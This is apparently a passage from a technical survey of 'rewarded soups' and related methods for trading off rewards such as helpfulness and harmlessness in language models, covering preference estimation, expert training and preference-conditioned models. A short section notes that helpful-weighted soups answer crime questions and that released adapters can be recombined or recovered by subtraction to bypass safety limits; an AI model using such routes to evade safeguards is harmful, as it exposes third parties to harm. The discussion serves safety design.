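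Suppose reply A scores 0.5 higher than reply B on helpfulness and 0.3 lower on harmlessness. A user who puts weight μ on helpfulness and 1 − μ on harmlessness prefers A if 0.5μ > 0.3(1 − μ), so a user who chooses A has a μ above 0.375. In a second pair, one reply is 0.3 better on helpfulness and 0.5 worse on harmlessness. If the user rejects that reply, μ must be below 0.625. The two choices together place μ between 0.375 and 0.625. The provider would have learned nothing about μ from a pair in which one reply is better on both rewards.

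Real people are inconsistent, so the usual method replaces these hard limits with probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the user picks A is

σ( Σᵢ μᵢ (rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)) / τ ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and τ measures how erratic the choices are. The provider looks for the weights that make the user's actual choices most likely.

The best evidence from real users comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They asked 28 volunteers to choose between two replies to each of 30 prompts, and used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. For the remaining 15 prompts, the choice was between a GPT-4o reply and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). No volunteer compared a reply adapted to their own weights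 with one adapted to someone else's, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

Choosing the questions well means users have to answer fewer of them. Shenfeld and colleagues picked the pairs of replies for which the user's choice was most uncertain given the answers so far. In a test with simulated users, 15 such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. They also found that learned weights did better than asking people to describe themselves. On a dataset where participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot, replies that followed those instructions beat ordinary replies 62% of the time, as judged by a language model, while replies based on weights learned from five choices did so 77% of the time.

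People's choices of images show a similar pattern. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights over 50 visual qualities to the choices of 631 users. For users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, their fitted weights predicted 77% of new choices, compared with 69% for a single set shared by all users. The gain is useful, but shared taste accounted for most of what could be predicted. A text service could copy the method's approach to users with little history, which is to start from the shared weights and learn only how each person differs.

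Unlike these two systems, the one by Shen and colleagues merges experts, using the average of all plausible weights as λ. A user who has made no choices gets the uniform merge. After 100 choices, simulated users preferred their own merge to the uniform one in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. There was some gain after only 10 choices.

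The weights were still very uncertain in simulations with 10 and 25 choices. The ranges Shen and colleagues calculated were about as wide as they would have been with no choices at all. A provider can use such estimates to improve a model, but they are too uncertain to justify telling a user "you care 30% about accuracy".

Shen and colleagues also compared their merges with models trained individually by a small DPO run on each user's choices. After 100 choices, users preferred the individually trained model in 62% of decided comparisons for summaries, 92% for captions and 64% for stories. With 500 choices, the merge won narrowly on summaries and the two were level on stories, but individual training still won 84% on captions. So merging isn't the best way to satisfy one user who has given plenty of feedback, but it takes far less storage when there are many users. At 0.19 GB per adapter,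 a million individually trained users would need 190 terabytes, whereas a soup needs a few numbers per user.

### Spectral Souping

The methods above estimate how much a user cares about each reward and use the same numbers as merging coefficients, though they may not work well for that purpose. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) learns the coefficients directly, in four steps.

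1. Train K experts in advance, each on pairs of replies ranked by a different preference.
2. Show the user two replies and record the choice.
3. For each expert, calculate how much more it favours the chosen reply than the rejected one, relative to the starting model. This number, Δₖ, is a difference in log-probabilities, so the system doesn't need a separate reward model.
4. Adjust λ so that σ(Σₖ λₖΔₖ), the predicted chance of the user's choice, is high.

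The last step is ordinary logistic regression, which takes almost no computation. Chow and colleagues also derive a version that updates after every choice. It stores the current estimate λ and its uncertainty S. With one expert, the new values are

1/S′ = 1/S + p(1 − p)Δ² and λ′ = λ + (1 − p)S′Δ,

where p is the probability that the old estimate gave to the user's choice. Start with λ = 0 and S = 1. If the user picks a reply that the expert favours by Δ = 1, then p = 0.5, S falls to 0.8 and λ rises to 0.4. A second choice in the same direction raises λ to only 0.67, because the system already half expected it. If the second choice goes the other way (Δ = −1), λ returns almost exactly to zero.

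The name refers to a theoretical argument that, for any reward, the best adjustments to a model's token scores are weighted sums of features the starting model already computes. If so, a modest number of experts can approximate the adjustment for any user. Chow and colleagues say this brings their method arbitrarily close to a model trained for the individual, but their theorem is weaker than that. It assumes that every reward is a linear function of the features, and, as they acknowledge later, the bound on the loss doesn't shrink to zero even when the experts cover everything a user could want.

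They tested the method on general questions with 30 experts, on writing prompts for an image generator with 32, and on sleep coaching with 15. Averaged over the test users, it reached 83%, 88% and 72%, respectively, of the performance of a model trained for each user by RLHF. It also beat Personalized Soups, even after they tuned that method's weights. These percentages depend on where each score's zero is set, so they are hard to interpret on their own. Reward models, learned scoring functions and a language model with a marking scheme simulated all the test users.

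Removing too many experts sharply reduced performance. The minimum was about seven experts for general questions, five for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. This suggests that three experts may be too few for a soup, since real users may differ in more ways than three rewards can express.

The more accurate version of Spectral Souping mixes the experts' token scores during generation instead of averaging their weights, so every relevant expert has to run for every token. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the same way of estimating coefficients, adapted to merged weights, did better than their own method on all three tasks after 100 choices. The adapted method allows negative coefficients. It also averaged the adapters' products, while Shen and colleagues' method averaged their factors, an inexact shortcut. The better coefficients may therefore explain only part of the difference.

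### How much should users be allowed to choose?

A user's preferences about tone or length mostly affect that user, but a preference for less harmlessness can affect other people. On Beaver, the soups with most of the weight on the helpful expert have safety scores close to zero, and they answer questions about how to commit crimes when a safer soup would refuse. Someone who asks how to burgle a house may be satisfied with the answer, but the homeowner, who could be harmed by it, has no say in the weighting.

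I think limits on a user's choice of weighting should depend on who bears the consequences, rather than on whether the user's preferences are good or bad. The provider has to set a limit where others bear them, but the case for user control is strong where only the user does. Jang and colleagues point out that a model trained on average preferences ignores people with unusual ones, and a provider has no particular claim to know better than a reader how long an answer should be.

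A provider can easily enforce a limit on λ on its server, but it needs to choose the limit carefully. To keep the average safety score on Beaver at 0.65 or higher, it could allow λ up to about 0.41. The score would fall to 0.44 at λ = 0.47, so the limit should leave a margin. The provider also needs to test values between the two ends of the permitted range, because the score can fall well below a straight line between the two Beaver experts. At λ = 0.6, that line predicts a safety score of about 0.41, but the real score is 0.12. An average of 0.65 could also mean that the model refuses most dangerous questions and gives full instructions for the rest. A second limit, on the share of replies that are seriously harmful, would catch this.

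A single limit for all prompts is also cruder than necessary. Kong and colleagues' example of holiday destinations and burglary suggests a better arrangement, in which the user's setting applies to ordinary questions and the provider's setting to risky ones. Most users would then hardly notice the limit. The provider would need a reliable way to recognise risky questions, though, and people will try to disguise them. Some users, like the chemists in the first section, have a good reason to want a wider range of settings, and a provider could give them one after checking who they are.

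Users' choices are also a poor way to set the weight on harmlessness. To learn how much a user values it, the system would have to show a refusal next to a harmful answer, which gives the user the harmful answer whichever one they choose. It makes more sense for the provider to fix that weight and learn the others from choices.

A provider that publishes the experts can't enforce any of these limits. Anyone with the base model and the adapters can choose any λ, including one that puts all the weight on the helpful expert, which is unsafe by itself. A developer who wants to release a soup openly should probably release a few merged models instead. This protects only partially, because anyone with two merged models that combine the same two experts in different proportions can recover both experts by subtraction.

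The worry about reinforcing users' biases is harder to settle, and it applies most to systems that learn from choices. If someone tends to pick replies that agree with them, the system will give more weight to whichever rewards go with agreement, and later comparisons will come from a model that already agrees more. None of the studies above followed users long enough to see whether this happens. A soup helps limit the problem because it can only move between the rewards its developer chose. If there is no expert for flattery or for a political side, no amount of feedback will create one, although an expert trained for friendliness might bring some flattery with it. The provider can also keep accuracy out of users' control, show people their current settings, and let them reset to the default. These measures take little effort, and they seem a better response to the worry than giving everyone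 the same model.

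## Changing how the experts are trained

Ordinary rewarded soups often perform worse than joint training when the rewards conflict. Four later methods address this by changing how the experts are trained. One mixes the rewards, another merges the experts repeatedly during training, a third drops training examples on which the rewards disagree, and the fourth alters the model so that the experts' effects add up exactly.

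### Mixing the rewards

*Bone Soups* keeps one expert per reward but trains each on a mix of all the rewards. An expert's main reward gets a share β, and the others split the rest equally. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient of earlier sections.)

1. Choose β between 0.5 and 1.
2. Write each expert's mix as a column of a matrix B. For two rewards and β = 0.7, the columns are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7).
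3. Train each expert with MORL on the weighted sum in its column.
4. For a user with preference vector μ, merge with λ = B⁻¹μ.

The last step finds the coefficients for which the experts' mixes add up to the user's own. For n rewards it reduces to

λᵢ = (μᵢ − c) / (β − c), where c = (1 − β)/(n − 1).

With β = 0.7, a user with preferences μ = (0.6, 0.4) gets merging weights λ = (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A user with μ = (0.9, 0.1) gets λ = (1.5, −0.5). Neither expert was trained on a mix as lopsided as 90/10, so the merged model has to extrapolate beyond the first expert, away from the second. Six of the 11 preferences on a grid with steps of 0.1 require a negative weight.

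| β | λ for μ = (0.6, 0.4) | λ for μ = (0.9, 0.1) | λ for μ = (1, 0) | Training noise for μ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) | (3, −2) | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.75, −0.75) | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.17, −0.17) | (1.33, −0.33) | 1.4 |
| 1 (plain soup) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Experts trained on similar mixes of rewards lie closer together, so negative coefficients are less risky here than in the earlier test, where coefficients of 5 and −4 made a model repeat one word. In the quadratic model, if the rewards have the same curvature, an expert trained on a 70/30 mix lies 30% of the way from one single-reward expert to the other. Merging the mixed-reward experts with λ = B⁻¹μ then gives the same model as merging the single-reward experts with λ = μ. So mixing rewards during training can help only if the curvatures differ,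 or if training on several rewards works better than training on one.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of a small β. Large coefficients of opposite sign amplify the random differences between training runs. If those differences are independent and equally large, a user who cares about only one reward gets 3.6 times as much of this noise at β = 0.6 as from a single expert. Such a user can also get a systematically lower reward. In the two-reward example from the section on averaging, experts trained on 60/40 mixes give a user with equal weights almost exactly the best possible model, but a user who cares only about the first reward gets −0.87 instead of the 0 achieved by the expert trained on that reward alone.

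### Results for mixed rewards

The hypervolumes favour the mixed experts on all six pairs of rewards.

| Rewards | Plain soup | Mixed experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 | 17% |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Summaries: accuracy and preference | 0.61 | 1.12 | 84% |
| Answers: accuracy and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Answers: completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 5% |
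| Answers: accuracy and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 18% |

The plain soups used λ = μ, but this hardly affects hypervolume. On the question-answering task, *Bone Soups* repeated the training with three random seeds, and the mixed experts did better each time.

The matrix inversion is necessary. With λ = μ, the mixed experts did worse than the plain soup on the accuracy and completeness pair, and only slightly better on the other two question-answering pairs. This is expected because, with β = 0.6, setting λ = μ can only produce balances between 60/40 and 40/60.

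To choose β, the developer trains a full set of experts with each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the usual steps, then keeps the β with the highest hypervolume. This adds 60% to the number of training steps, or 40% if the developer can continue the runs with the chosen β instead of restarting.

The search for β may not be worth the compute, and a developer could reasonably set β = 0.7 instead. The search picked 0.6 for all three question-answering pairs, but after full training 0.7 was better for completeness and relevance (0.89 against 0.86) and 0.8 was slightly better for accuracy and completeness (0.21 against 0.20). All three values beat the plain soup on every pair, and so did eight matrices with randomly chosen mixes.

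### How much comes from extrapolation?

*Bone Soups* makes another change that has nothing to do with mixing rewards. After merging, it pushes the model further from the starting model:

θ = θ₀ + (1 + α)(θ(λ) − θ₀),

where the developer picks α from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5 on validation prompts. The paper describes this step only for its own method. If the plain soups went without it, the table above credits mixed rewards with whatever extrapolation contributed.

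That contribution could be large. For the ideal expert from the section on training, multiplying the change in log-probabilities by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by 1.5. If log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the weights, setting α = 0.5 makes a model trained with a coefficient of 0.2 behave like one trained with about 0.13. Such a model should score higher on the training rewards whether or not its experts were trained on mixed rewards. Hypervolume increases with these scores but doesn't measure the model's greater distance from the starting model.

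The published results don't show how much of the gain comes from mixing rewards and how much from extrapolation. The only test without extrapolation covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and it shows a worse front but gives no figures. One reason to suspect extrapolation is that the largest gain came on summaries. Mixing rewards should help most when the rewards conflict, and summary rewards usually conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. But the mixed-reward experts for question answering were already more accurate before any merging, so extrapolation is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

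Anyone with a plain soup can answer the question for their own task by applying the same formula to the soup. This needs no training, so it would be sensible to try it before retraining the experts.

### Merging during training

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* describes a method that merges the experts repeatedly during training, instead of only once at the end as in an ordinary soup. Each expert trains on its own reward for m steps, then the developer averages the experts and restarts each one from the average. This repeats until the experts have trained for T steps, and a last merge gives the final model.

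Setting m = T gives the plain soup. Setting m = 1 gives MORL, because if every expert takes one gradient step of size η from the same weights ρ, their average is

ρ − η Σᵢ wᵢ∇Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss for reward i and wᵢ its fixed preference weight. This is a single step on the weighted sum. Intermediate values of m let the experts specialise for a while without drifting far apart.

The experiments used three equally weighted rewards per task. For molecules and DNA sequences, they merged the experts about 25 times. For a three-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, they merged the experts every 40 steps over 160 steps of training.

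| Task and algorithm | MORL | Plain soup | Iterative soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, PPO | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences, PPO | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| DNA sequences, RLOO | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| Summaries, PPO | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

These are average scores. Higher is better, but scores can't be compared between tasks. The iterative soup scores 7% higher than the plain one on molecules, 5% higher on DNA and 2% higher on summaries. But with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO, the gain on DNA almost disappears, and the plain soup's sequences score more evenly across the three rewards. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a difference of 0.002 isn't meaningful, and the 2% gain on summaries may not be either.

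The molecule and DNA scores also measure something different from the fronts in earlier sections. Each is an average over one model's best outputs, meaning those that no other output beats on all the rewards. This suits a chemist who will keep a few candidates out of 10,000, but it is less suited to chat, where a user sees only one reply.

The paper's theorem gives little support for merging at intermediate intervals. For convex losses, it bounds how far the final model can fall short of the best one, and the bound contains a term that grows with (m − 1)². When all the experts train in every round, as they did in these experiments, the bound is lowest at m = 1, which is MORL. The support for a larger m therefore comes from the experiments. If every method ran for the stated number of steps, the comparison with MORL was uneven, because the three experts together received three times as much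 training as the single MORL model.

The main drawback for a rewarded soup is that the developer has to fix the balance between rewards before training. Every merge during training uses the preference weights, and the final experts have trained apart for only m steps, so changing λ in the last merge would probably change the model very little. Serving another balance properly means repeating the whole process, which soups were supposed to make unnecessary. The paper treats preferences that change over time as outside its scope.

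The experts also can't train independently any more. At every merge, all of them have to stop, wait for the slowest and exchange weights. This is tolerable on one cluster, especially with small adapters, but it prevents separate teams from training experts on their own schedules.

### Training on examples where the values agree

*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains its experts with DPO on pairs of replies, but changes the data first. In many pairs from a helpfulness dataset, the preferred reply is more helpful but less harmless, so training on them also makes the helpful expert less harmless. *VC-Soup* removes such pairs.

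For each pair, they score both replies with a reward model for every value, put the scores on a common scale and record the gaps g₁, g₂ and so on between the preferred and the rejected reply. They then calculate

VC = Σⱼ gⱼ / (√n · ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector of gaps. The result is 1 if all n values favour the preferred reply equally and −1 if they all favour the rejected one equally. A pair with gaps of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness scores 0.83. If the harmlessness gap is −0.2 instead, the score is 0.55. With two values, a threshold of 0.7 keeps almost exactly the pairs where neither value prefers the rejected reply.

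Xu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpful expert, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmless expert, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain soup | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpful expert, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmless expert, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
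| Soup of filtered experts | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The filtered helpful expert alone beats the plain soup on both scores. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the data rather than from better merging. Merging still helps, since the filtered soup beats that expert on both scores.

However, filtering leaves users a much narrower choice. The two ordinary experts differ by 4.0 points in helpfulness and 3.7 in harmlessness, while the filtered ones differ by only 0.8 and 0.6. A user who wants the most harmless model available would do better with the ordinary harmless expert. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the threshold, with stricter filtering giving better but shorter fronts.

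With honesty added as a third value, the filtered soup averaged 2.39 across the three scores, against 0.19 for the plain soup. Honesty accounts for more than half of that difference because its scores have the widest range, but the filtered soup scored higher on all three. It also beat every other method tested when GPT-4 compared replies in pairs.

Their explanation is that filtering keeps the experts close together. The filtered experts did lie closer to each other in every layer, and their changes pointed in more similar directions. Xu and colleagues prove that the extra loss from merging is at most proportional to the squared distance between the experts. However, closeness is only good if the experts still offer a choice. If they all learned the same thing, the distance would be zero and merging them would be harmless but pointless.

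It is hard to predict from this test how well the method would work elsewhere. The starting model seems to have had no instruction tuning, since its sample answer to a question about robbing a neighbour is an invented news story. Training on pairs where all the values agree probably helps such a model learn to answer questions at all, so a model that already does this may gain less. Filtering also removes the examples that show what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, which is when a user's preference matters most.

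Filtering means less data to train on, but the developer needs a reward model for every value before training any expert.

### Making the updates add up

Averaging weights differs from averaging outputs because a network is not linear in its weights. For example, a network might multiply two weights that both start at 1. If one expert raises the first weight to 2 and the other raises the second to 2, each outputs 2, so the average of their outputs is also 2. The network with averaged weights outputs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

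Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoids this by training a linear approximation of the model:

f(x, θ₀) + J(x) τ.

The starting weights θ₀ stay frozen, J(x) is how the output for input x responds to a small change in each weight, and τ is the change that the expert learns. In the tiny network, the output becomes 1 plus the two changes, so the average of the experts outputs exactly 2. For a language model, averaging the experts' changes is then the same as averaging the scores they give each possible next token.

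Erdogan trained one update for helpfulness and one for verbosity on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 6,000 pairs of replies for each. Training took about 3.5 hours per update, versus 2.5 for ordinary DPO. Generating text is also slower, because the extra calculation runs for every token and the current code can't reuse earlier results in the usual way.

The advantage is clearest when the coefficients add up to more than one. This table shows how often the model gives the more helpful of two replies a higher probability as more of the verbosity update is added to the full helpfulness update.

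| Amount of verbosity update | Ordinary DPO | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

With ordinary DPO, adding half of the verbosity update destroys what the model had learned about helpfulness, while the linear version barely changes. But when the coefficients sum to one, as they do in a rewarded soup, the two methods performed similarly, with accuracies of 0.71 to 0.80 for ordinary DPO and 0.69 to 0.79 for the linear version. The linear version might be more useful combined with *Bone Soups*, which leaves the region between its experts, but nobody seems to have tried this.

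The scores for generated replies are much less convincing. The ordinary helpfulness model scored 31.5 for helpfulness in one series of tests and about 51 in two others, although its settings were the same. Moving all the weight from the linear helpfulness update to the verbosity update raised the helpfulness score from 51.8 to 56.7, when it should have lowered it. The verbosity updates may not have learned much, since they matched the verbosity labels on less than 40% of held-out pairs. The experiment used one small model, two rewards and 100 prompts for the generated replies, so it is best read as a demonstration that the technique runs. Erdogan also asks for larger tests before drawing conclusions about whether the technique is superior.

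### What each method gives up

| Method | Can the experts train separately? | To add a reward | Extra training | Choice of balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soup | Yes | Train one expert | None | Full |
| Mixed rewards | Yes, but every run needs every reward | Retrain all the experts | 40% to 60% to choose β, or none with a fixed β | Full, with extrapolation at the ends |
| Merging during training | No | Start again | A complete repeat for each new balance | Very little |
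| Filtered data | Yes, after filtering | Filter again and retrain all the experts | A reward model for each value, but less data per expert | Narrower |
| Linear approximation | Yes | Train one expert | About 40%, and slower generation | Full |

The entry for adding a reward to mixed experts may be too pessimistic. The merging formula only requires B to be invertible, so a developer could keep the old experts, which give the new reward no weight, and train one more on a mix that favours the new reward. This would break the symmetry of the original design, but the random matrices did well without it. A fault in one reward is harder to contain, because it affects every expert whose mix includes that reward.

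None of the four papers compares its method with the other three, so any ranking is tentative. Mixed rewards have the strongest evidence for the purpose of a rewarded soup, since they improved the front on several tasks and still let the developer choose the balance after training. Filtering looks attractive for a developer who already has reward models and wants a few good compromises rather than a wide range. Merging during training is an option for a developer who wants one fixed balance, but it is worth first checking whether plain MORL does as well with less compute.

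### What developers have documented

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, has published the most detailed account of merging in a production model. Its technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes how separate teams trained experts for abilities such as coding, mathematics, safety and working in many languages. Cohere first averaged experts trained on example answers, then used the result as the starting point for new experts trained on preferences, and averaged those too. This resembles merging during training, but with only two rounds.

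Some of these experts did learn from different rewards. The code expert's reward was the share of unit tests its program passed, or −1 if the reply contained no code, and its training also used preferences about style. The safety expert learned from preferences for helpful replies and from examples of safe ones. But Cohere divided the experts by ability rather than by competing standards for the same reply. It settled the balance between refusing too much and too little largely while training the safety expert and in later training.

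Cohere used ordinary weighted averages and chose the coefficients by hand, raising an expert's coefficient when the merged model was weak in that expert's area and then trying small changes. More complicated merging methods brought no significant improvement. Raising a coefficient usually improved performance in the expected area, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict. Evaluation took far more effort than merging because there were about 500 metrics to watch.

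Cohere's experience supports the general idea behind mixed rewards and filtered data. The company added a little data from other areas to every expert's training to keep the experts compatible, and found that even small differences in formatting could cause trouble. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than how good each one was. For instance, the strongest reasoning models were sometimes worse models to merge.

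*Command A* describes how Cohere averaged an expert with the model it started from, which recovered much of the ability that specialised training had damaged. *Bone Soups* extrapolates in the opposite direction, away from the starting model, and measures only the rewards being traded off, so it could miss this kind of damage. A developer who extrapolates should also test abilities that none of the rewards cover.

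After the second merge, Cohere trained the model further on examples and preferences, partly to repair faults that merging had introduced. This last phase improved the safety and helpfulness of replies more than any earlier step. Because of it, the released model is no longer an average of experts, and customers can't adjust its balance by changing coefficients. They can instead choose between a "contextual" and a "strict" safety mode through instructions in the system prompt.

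## Compared with one adjustable model and with mixing predictions

Two other methods also let a developer set the balance between rewards after training. A preference-conditioned model is a single model that takes the preference vector as an input. Multi-objective decoding uses the same experts as a soup but runs all of them for every token and mixes their predictions. The newest preference-conditioned models have beaten ordinary soups in most published tests, usually with no more training. Mixing predictions does about as well as merging weights or slightly better, but it takes several times as much computation to generate each reply.

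### Giving one model the preference

The simplest way to give a model the preference is to state it in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each quality. They asked their trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

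An ordinary language model hardly responds to such percentages, so the developer has to train it to do so. At each training step, the developer draws a random preference vector, writes it into the prompt and scores the reply by the sum of its rewards, weighted by that vector. A detailed answer to a risky question earns a high score under one vector and a low score under another, so the model has to use the vector to do well.

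Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of preference weights. The developer scores a collection of existing replies, writes each reply's scores into its prompt and trains the model to reproduce the reply. Later rounds also train on the best of the model's own replies. This supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning, but translating a preference into target scores requires knowing the range of each reward.

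Other methods put the user's preference into the model's weights. In Panacea (2024), each adapter is a sum of rank-one changes to a weight matrix. Some of these changes are the same for every user. Each adapter also has one change per reward, which the model multiplies by the weight the user gives that reward.

Conditional Language Policy (2024) is closer to a soup. It keeps separate parameters θᵢ for each reward and averages them with λ = μ, but it trains the averaged model instead of training the experts alone. If U is the user's utility, the chain rule gives

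∂U/∂θᵢ = μᵢ · ∇U(θ(μ)),

so every step improves a mixture, and each reward's parameters change in proportion to their share of it.

In the two-reward example from *Bone Soups*, separate training puts the experts at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Training the two endpoints together, with all preferences equally likely, would move them to about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). A user who weights the rewards equally would then get a utility of −2.65, compared with −3.50 from the midpoint of the separate experts, −2.86 from their best soup and −2.60 from the best possible model. Users who care about only one reward would do worse. For example, the utility for someone who cares only about the first reward would fall from 0 to −0.53.

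### Which preferences to train on

Most of these methods draw the training preferences from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate non-negative numbers that sum to one. When its parameter α is 1, all preference vectors are equally likely. Larger values favour balanced preferences, and smaller ones favour preferences with nearly all the weight on one reward.

The wrong α can make the model much less useful. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), an assistant trained with a low α could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. For summaries, the problem was a high α, which gave nearly the same rewards whatever the preference. Lee and colleagues also found that the best α depended on which rewards were combined. Of the three values they tried, α = 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst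 for humour and helpfulness.

Their solution is to adjust the distribution during training.

1. Draw eight prompts, with a preference for each from the current distribution.
2. Generate replies and score them, using roughly each score's rank within the batch so that no reward dominates because of its scale.
3. Shift the distribution towards preferences whose weighted scores are low.
4. Draw 64 prompts with preferences from the shifted distribution, and update the model on them with PPO.

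The reason is that a good average can hide badly served users. Suppose a change raises utility by 1 for 90% of the training preferences and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training would accept the change. The adjusted distribution would then sample the neglected preferences more often.

A model can score low without needing more training, because some preferences are hard to satisfy when the rewards conflict. Still, the method matched or beat every fixed setting Lee and colleagues tried. The gain was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but large for humour and helpfulness.

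### Results against soups

Multi-objective online DPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the preference weights in the prompt, generates two replies and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and reply B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, A wins by 0.76 to 0.54. With 20%, B wins by 0.66 to 0.34, so the model is trained to prefer the other reply from the same pair.

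This model got two passes over the prompts and each of a soup's two experts got one, so the total training was the same. The single model had a better Pareto front than a soup of experts trained with reinforcement learning, both on assistant replies and on summaries, with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

But Gupta and colleagues also made a soup from experts trained with online DPO, and the single model's front did not dominate that soup's front. This soup had the widest front and the highest scores on each separate reward. Some of the single model's lead over the ordinary soup therefore comes from the training algorithm, which a developer can also use for a soup. Gupta and colleagues still judge their model's compromises to be better, because each expert does badly on the reward it was not trained on.

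Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also compared replies from the single model and the other methods. The single model's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than theirs. The comparison used only 80/20 and 20/80 weightings, so it provides little evidence about the middle of the front.

Two later papers provide more evidence, and each also proposes its own method. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to online DPO that makes a reply less likely under a preference other than the one that produced it. This discourages the model from giving everyone the same reply. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row. Higher is better.

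| Test | Soup | Rewards-in-Context | Panacea | Online DPO | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: harmlessness, helpfulness | 8.79 | 6.60 | 7.72 | | 10.59 |
| Same: humour, helpfulness | 5.54 | 4.55 | 4.46 | | 8.87 |
| Same: summary quality, accuracy | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.79 | | 1.48 |
| Xie and colleagues: safety questions | 1.19 | 1.13 | | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Same: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.68 | 0.46 | | 1.68 | 1.98 |
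| Same: those two and humour | 1.82 | 2.00 | | 3.12 | 5.84 |

The two early methods usually do worse than the soup. Rewards-in-Context also did badly when Lee and colleagues scored its replies with reward models not used in training, which suggests it had learned the quirks of the original ones. Gupta and colleagues found that it covered a wide range of trade-offs early, then stopped improving.

The online DPO column is probably the fairest evidence for a single model, because Xie and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and had no reason to favor it. It beat the soup in all three of their tests. But when Lee and colleagues reran it on LLaMA-2-7B with adapters, its front collapsed, and further training barely widened it.

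A possible reason is that DPO uses only which reply wins. If a model's two replies differ little, or one is better on both rewards, the same reply wins under every preference. Training then doesn't teach the model to respond to the percentages. Lee and colleagues think the result depends on how readily the starting model already varies its replies. The original experiments used full fine-tuning, a larger model and longer training. A developer can check for this problem with little compute by generating pairs of replies from the starting model and counting how often the winner changes with the preference.

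Lee and colleagues' own method, a single adjustable model, leads the soup by 20% on the first pair of rewards and by 60% on the other two pairs. Both methods used the same PPO settings. The figures are averages over five seeds, and the variation was far smaller than the gaps. The single model took 8.95 GPU-hours to train and the soup took 18.53, because the soup needed two training runs instead of one. The single model also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when other reward models scored the results.

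The soups in these tests set λ = μ. Better coefficients would hardly change the hypervolumes, but they would probably improve the utility of the worst-served preference, another of Lee and colleagues' measures. On the first pair, the single model scored 0.76 on this measure and the soup scored 0.29.

The same experiments help separate the two sources of *Bone Soups*' advantage, extrapolation and training experts on mixed rewards. Lee and colleagues left out extrapolation, and soups of mixed-reward experts still beat plain soups by 8%, 26% and 59% on the three pairs. On summaries, they scored about the same as the single model (1.47 against 1.48). These soups used β = 0.7; with β = 0.6, the value favoured in the original paper, the front collapsed on the assistant task.

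### An example from image generation

*ParetoSlider* applies the same idea to image and video generators. It adds small modules that turn the preference vector into adjustments to the network's layers. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, these modules add about seven million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model. Training samples preferences evenly but also includes some that put all the weight on one reward, because random sampling almost never produces them.

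The main test was to generate images between a photograph and a sketch, which is hard for a soup because the two rewards are direct opposites. The following results come from measures that were not used in training.

| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Largest visual jump between settings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model | 0.024 | 0.529 |
| Rewritten prompts, no training | 0.011 | 0.615 |
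| Soup | 0.010 | 0.625 |
| Separate run for each weighting | 0.007 | 0.666 |

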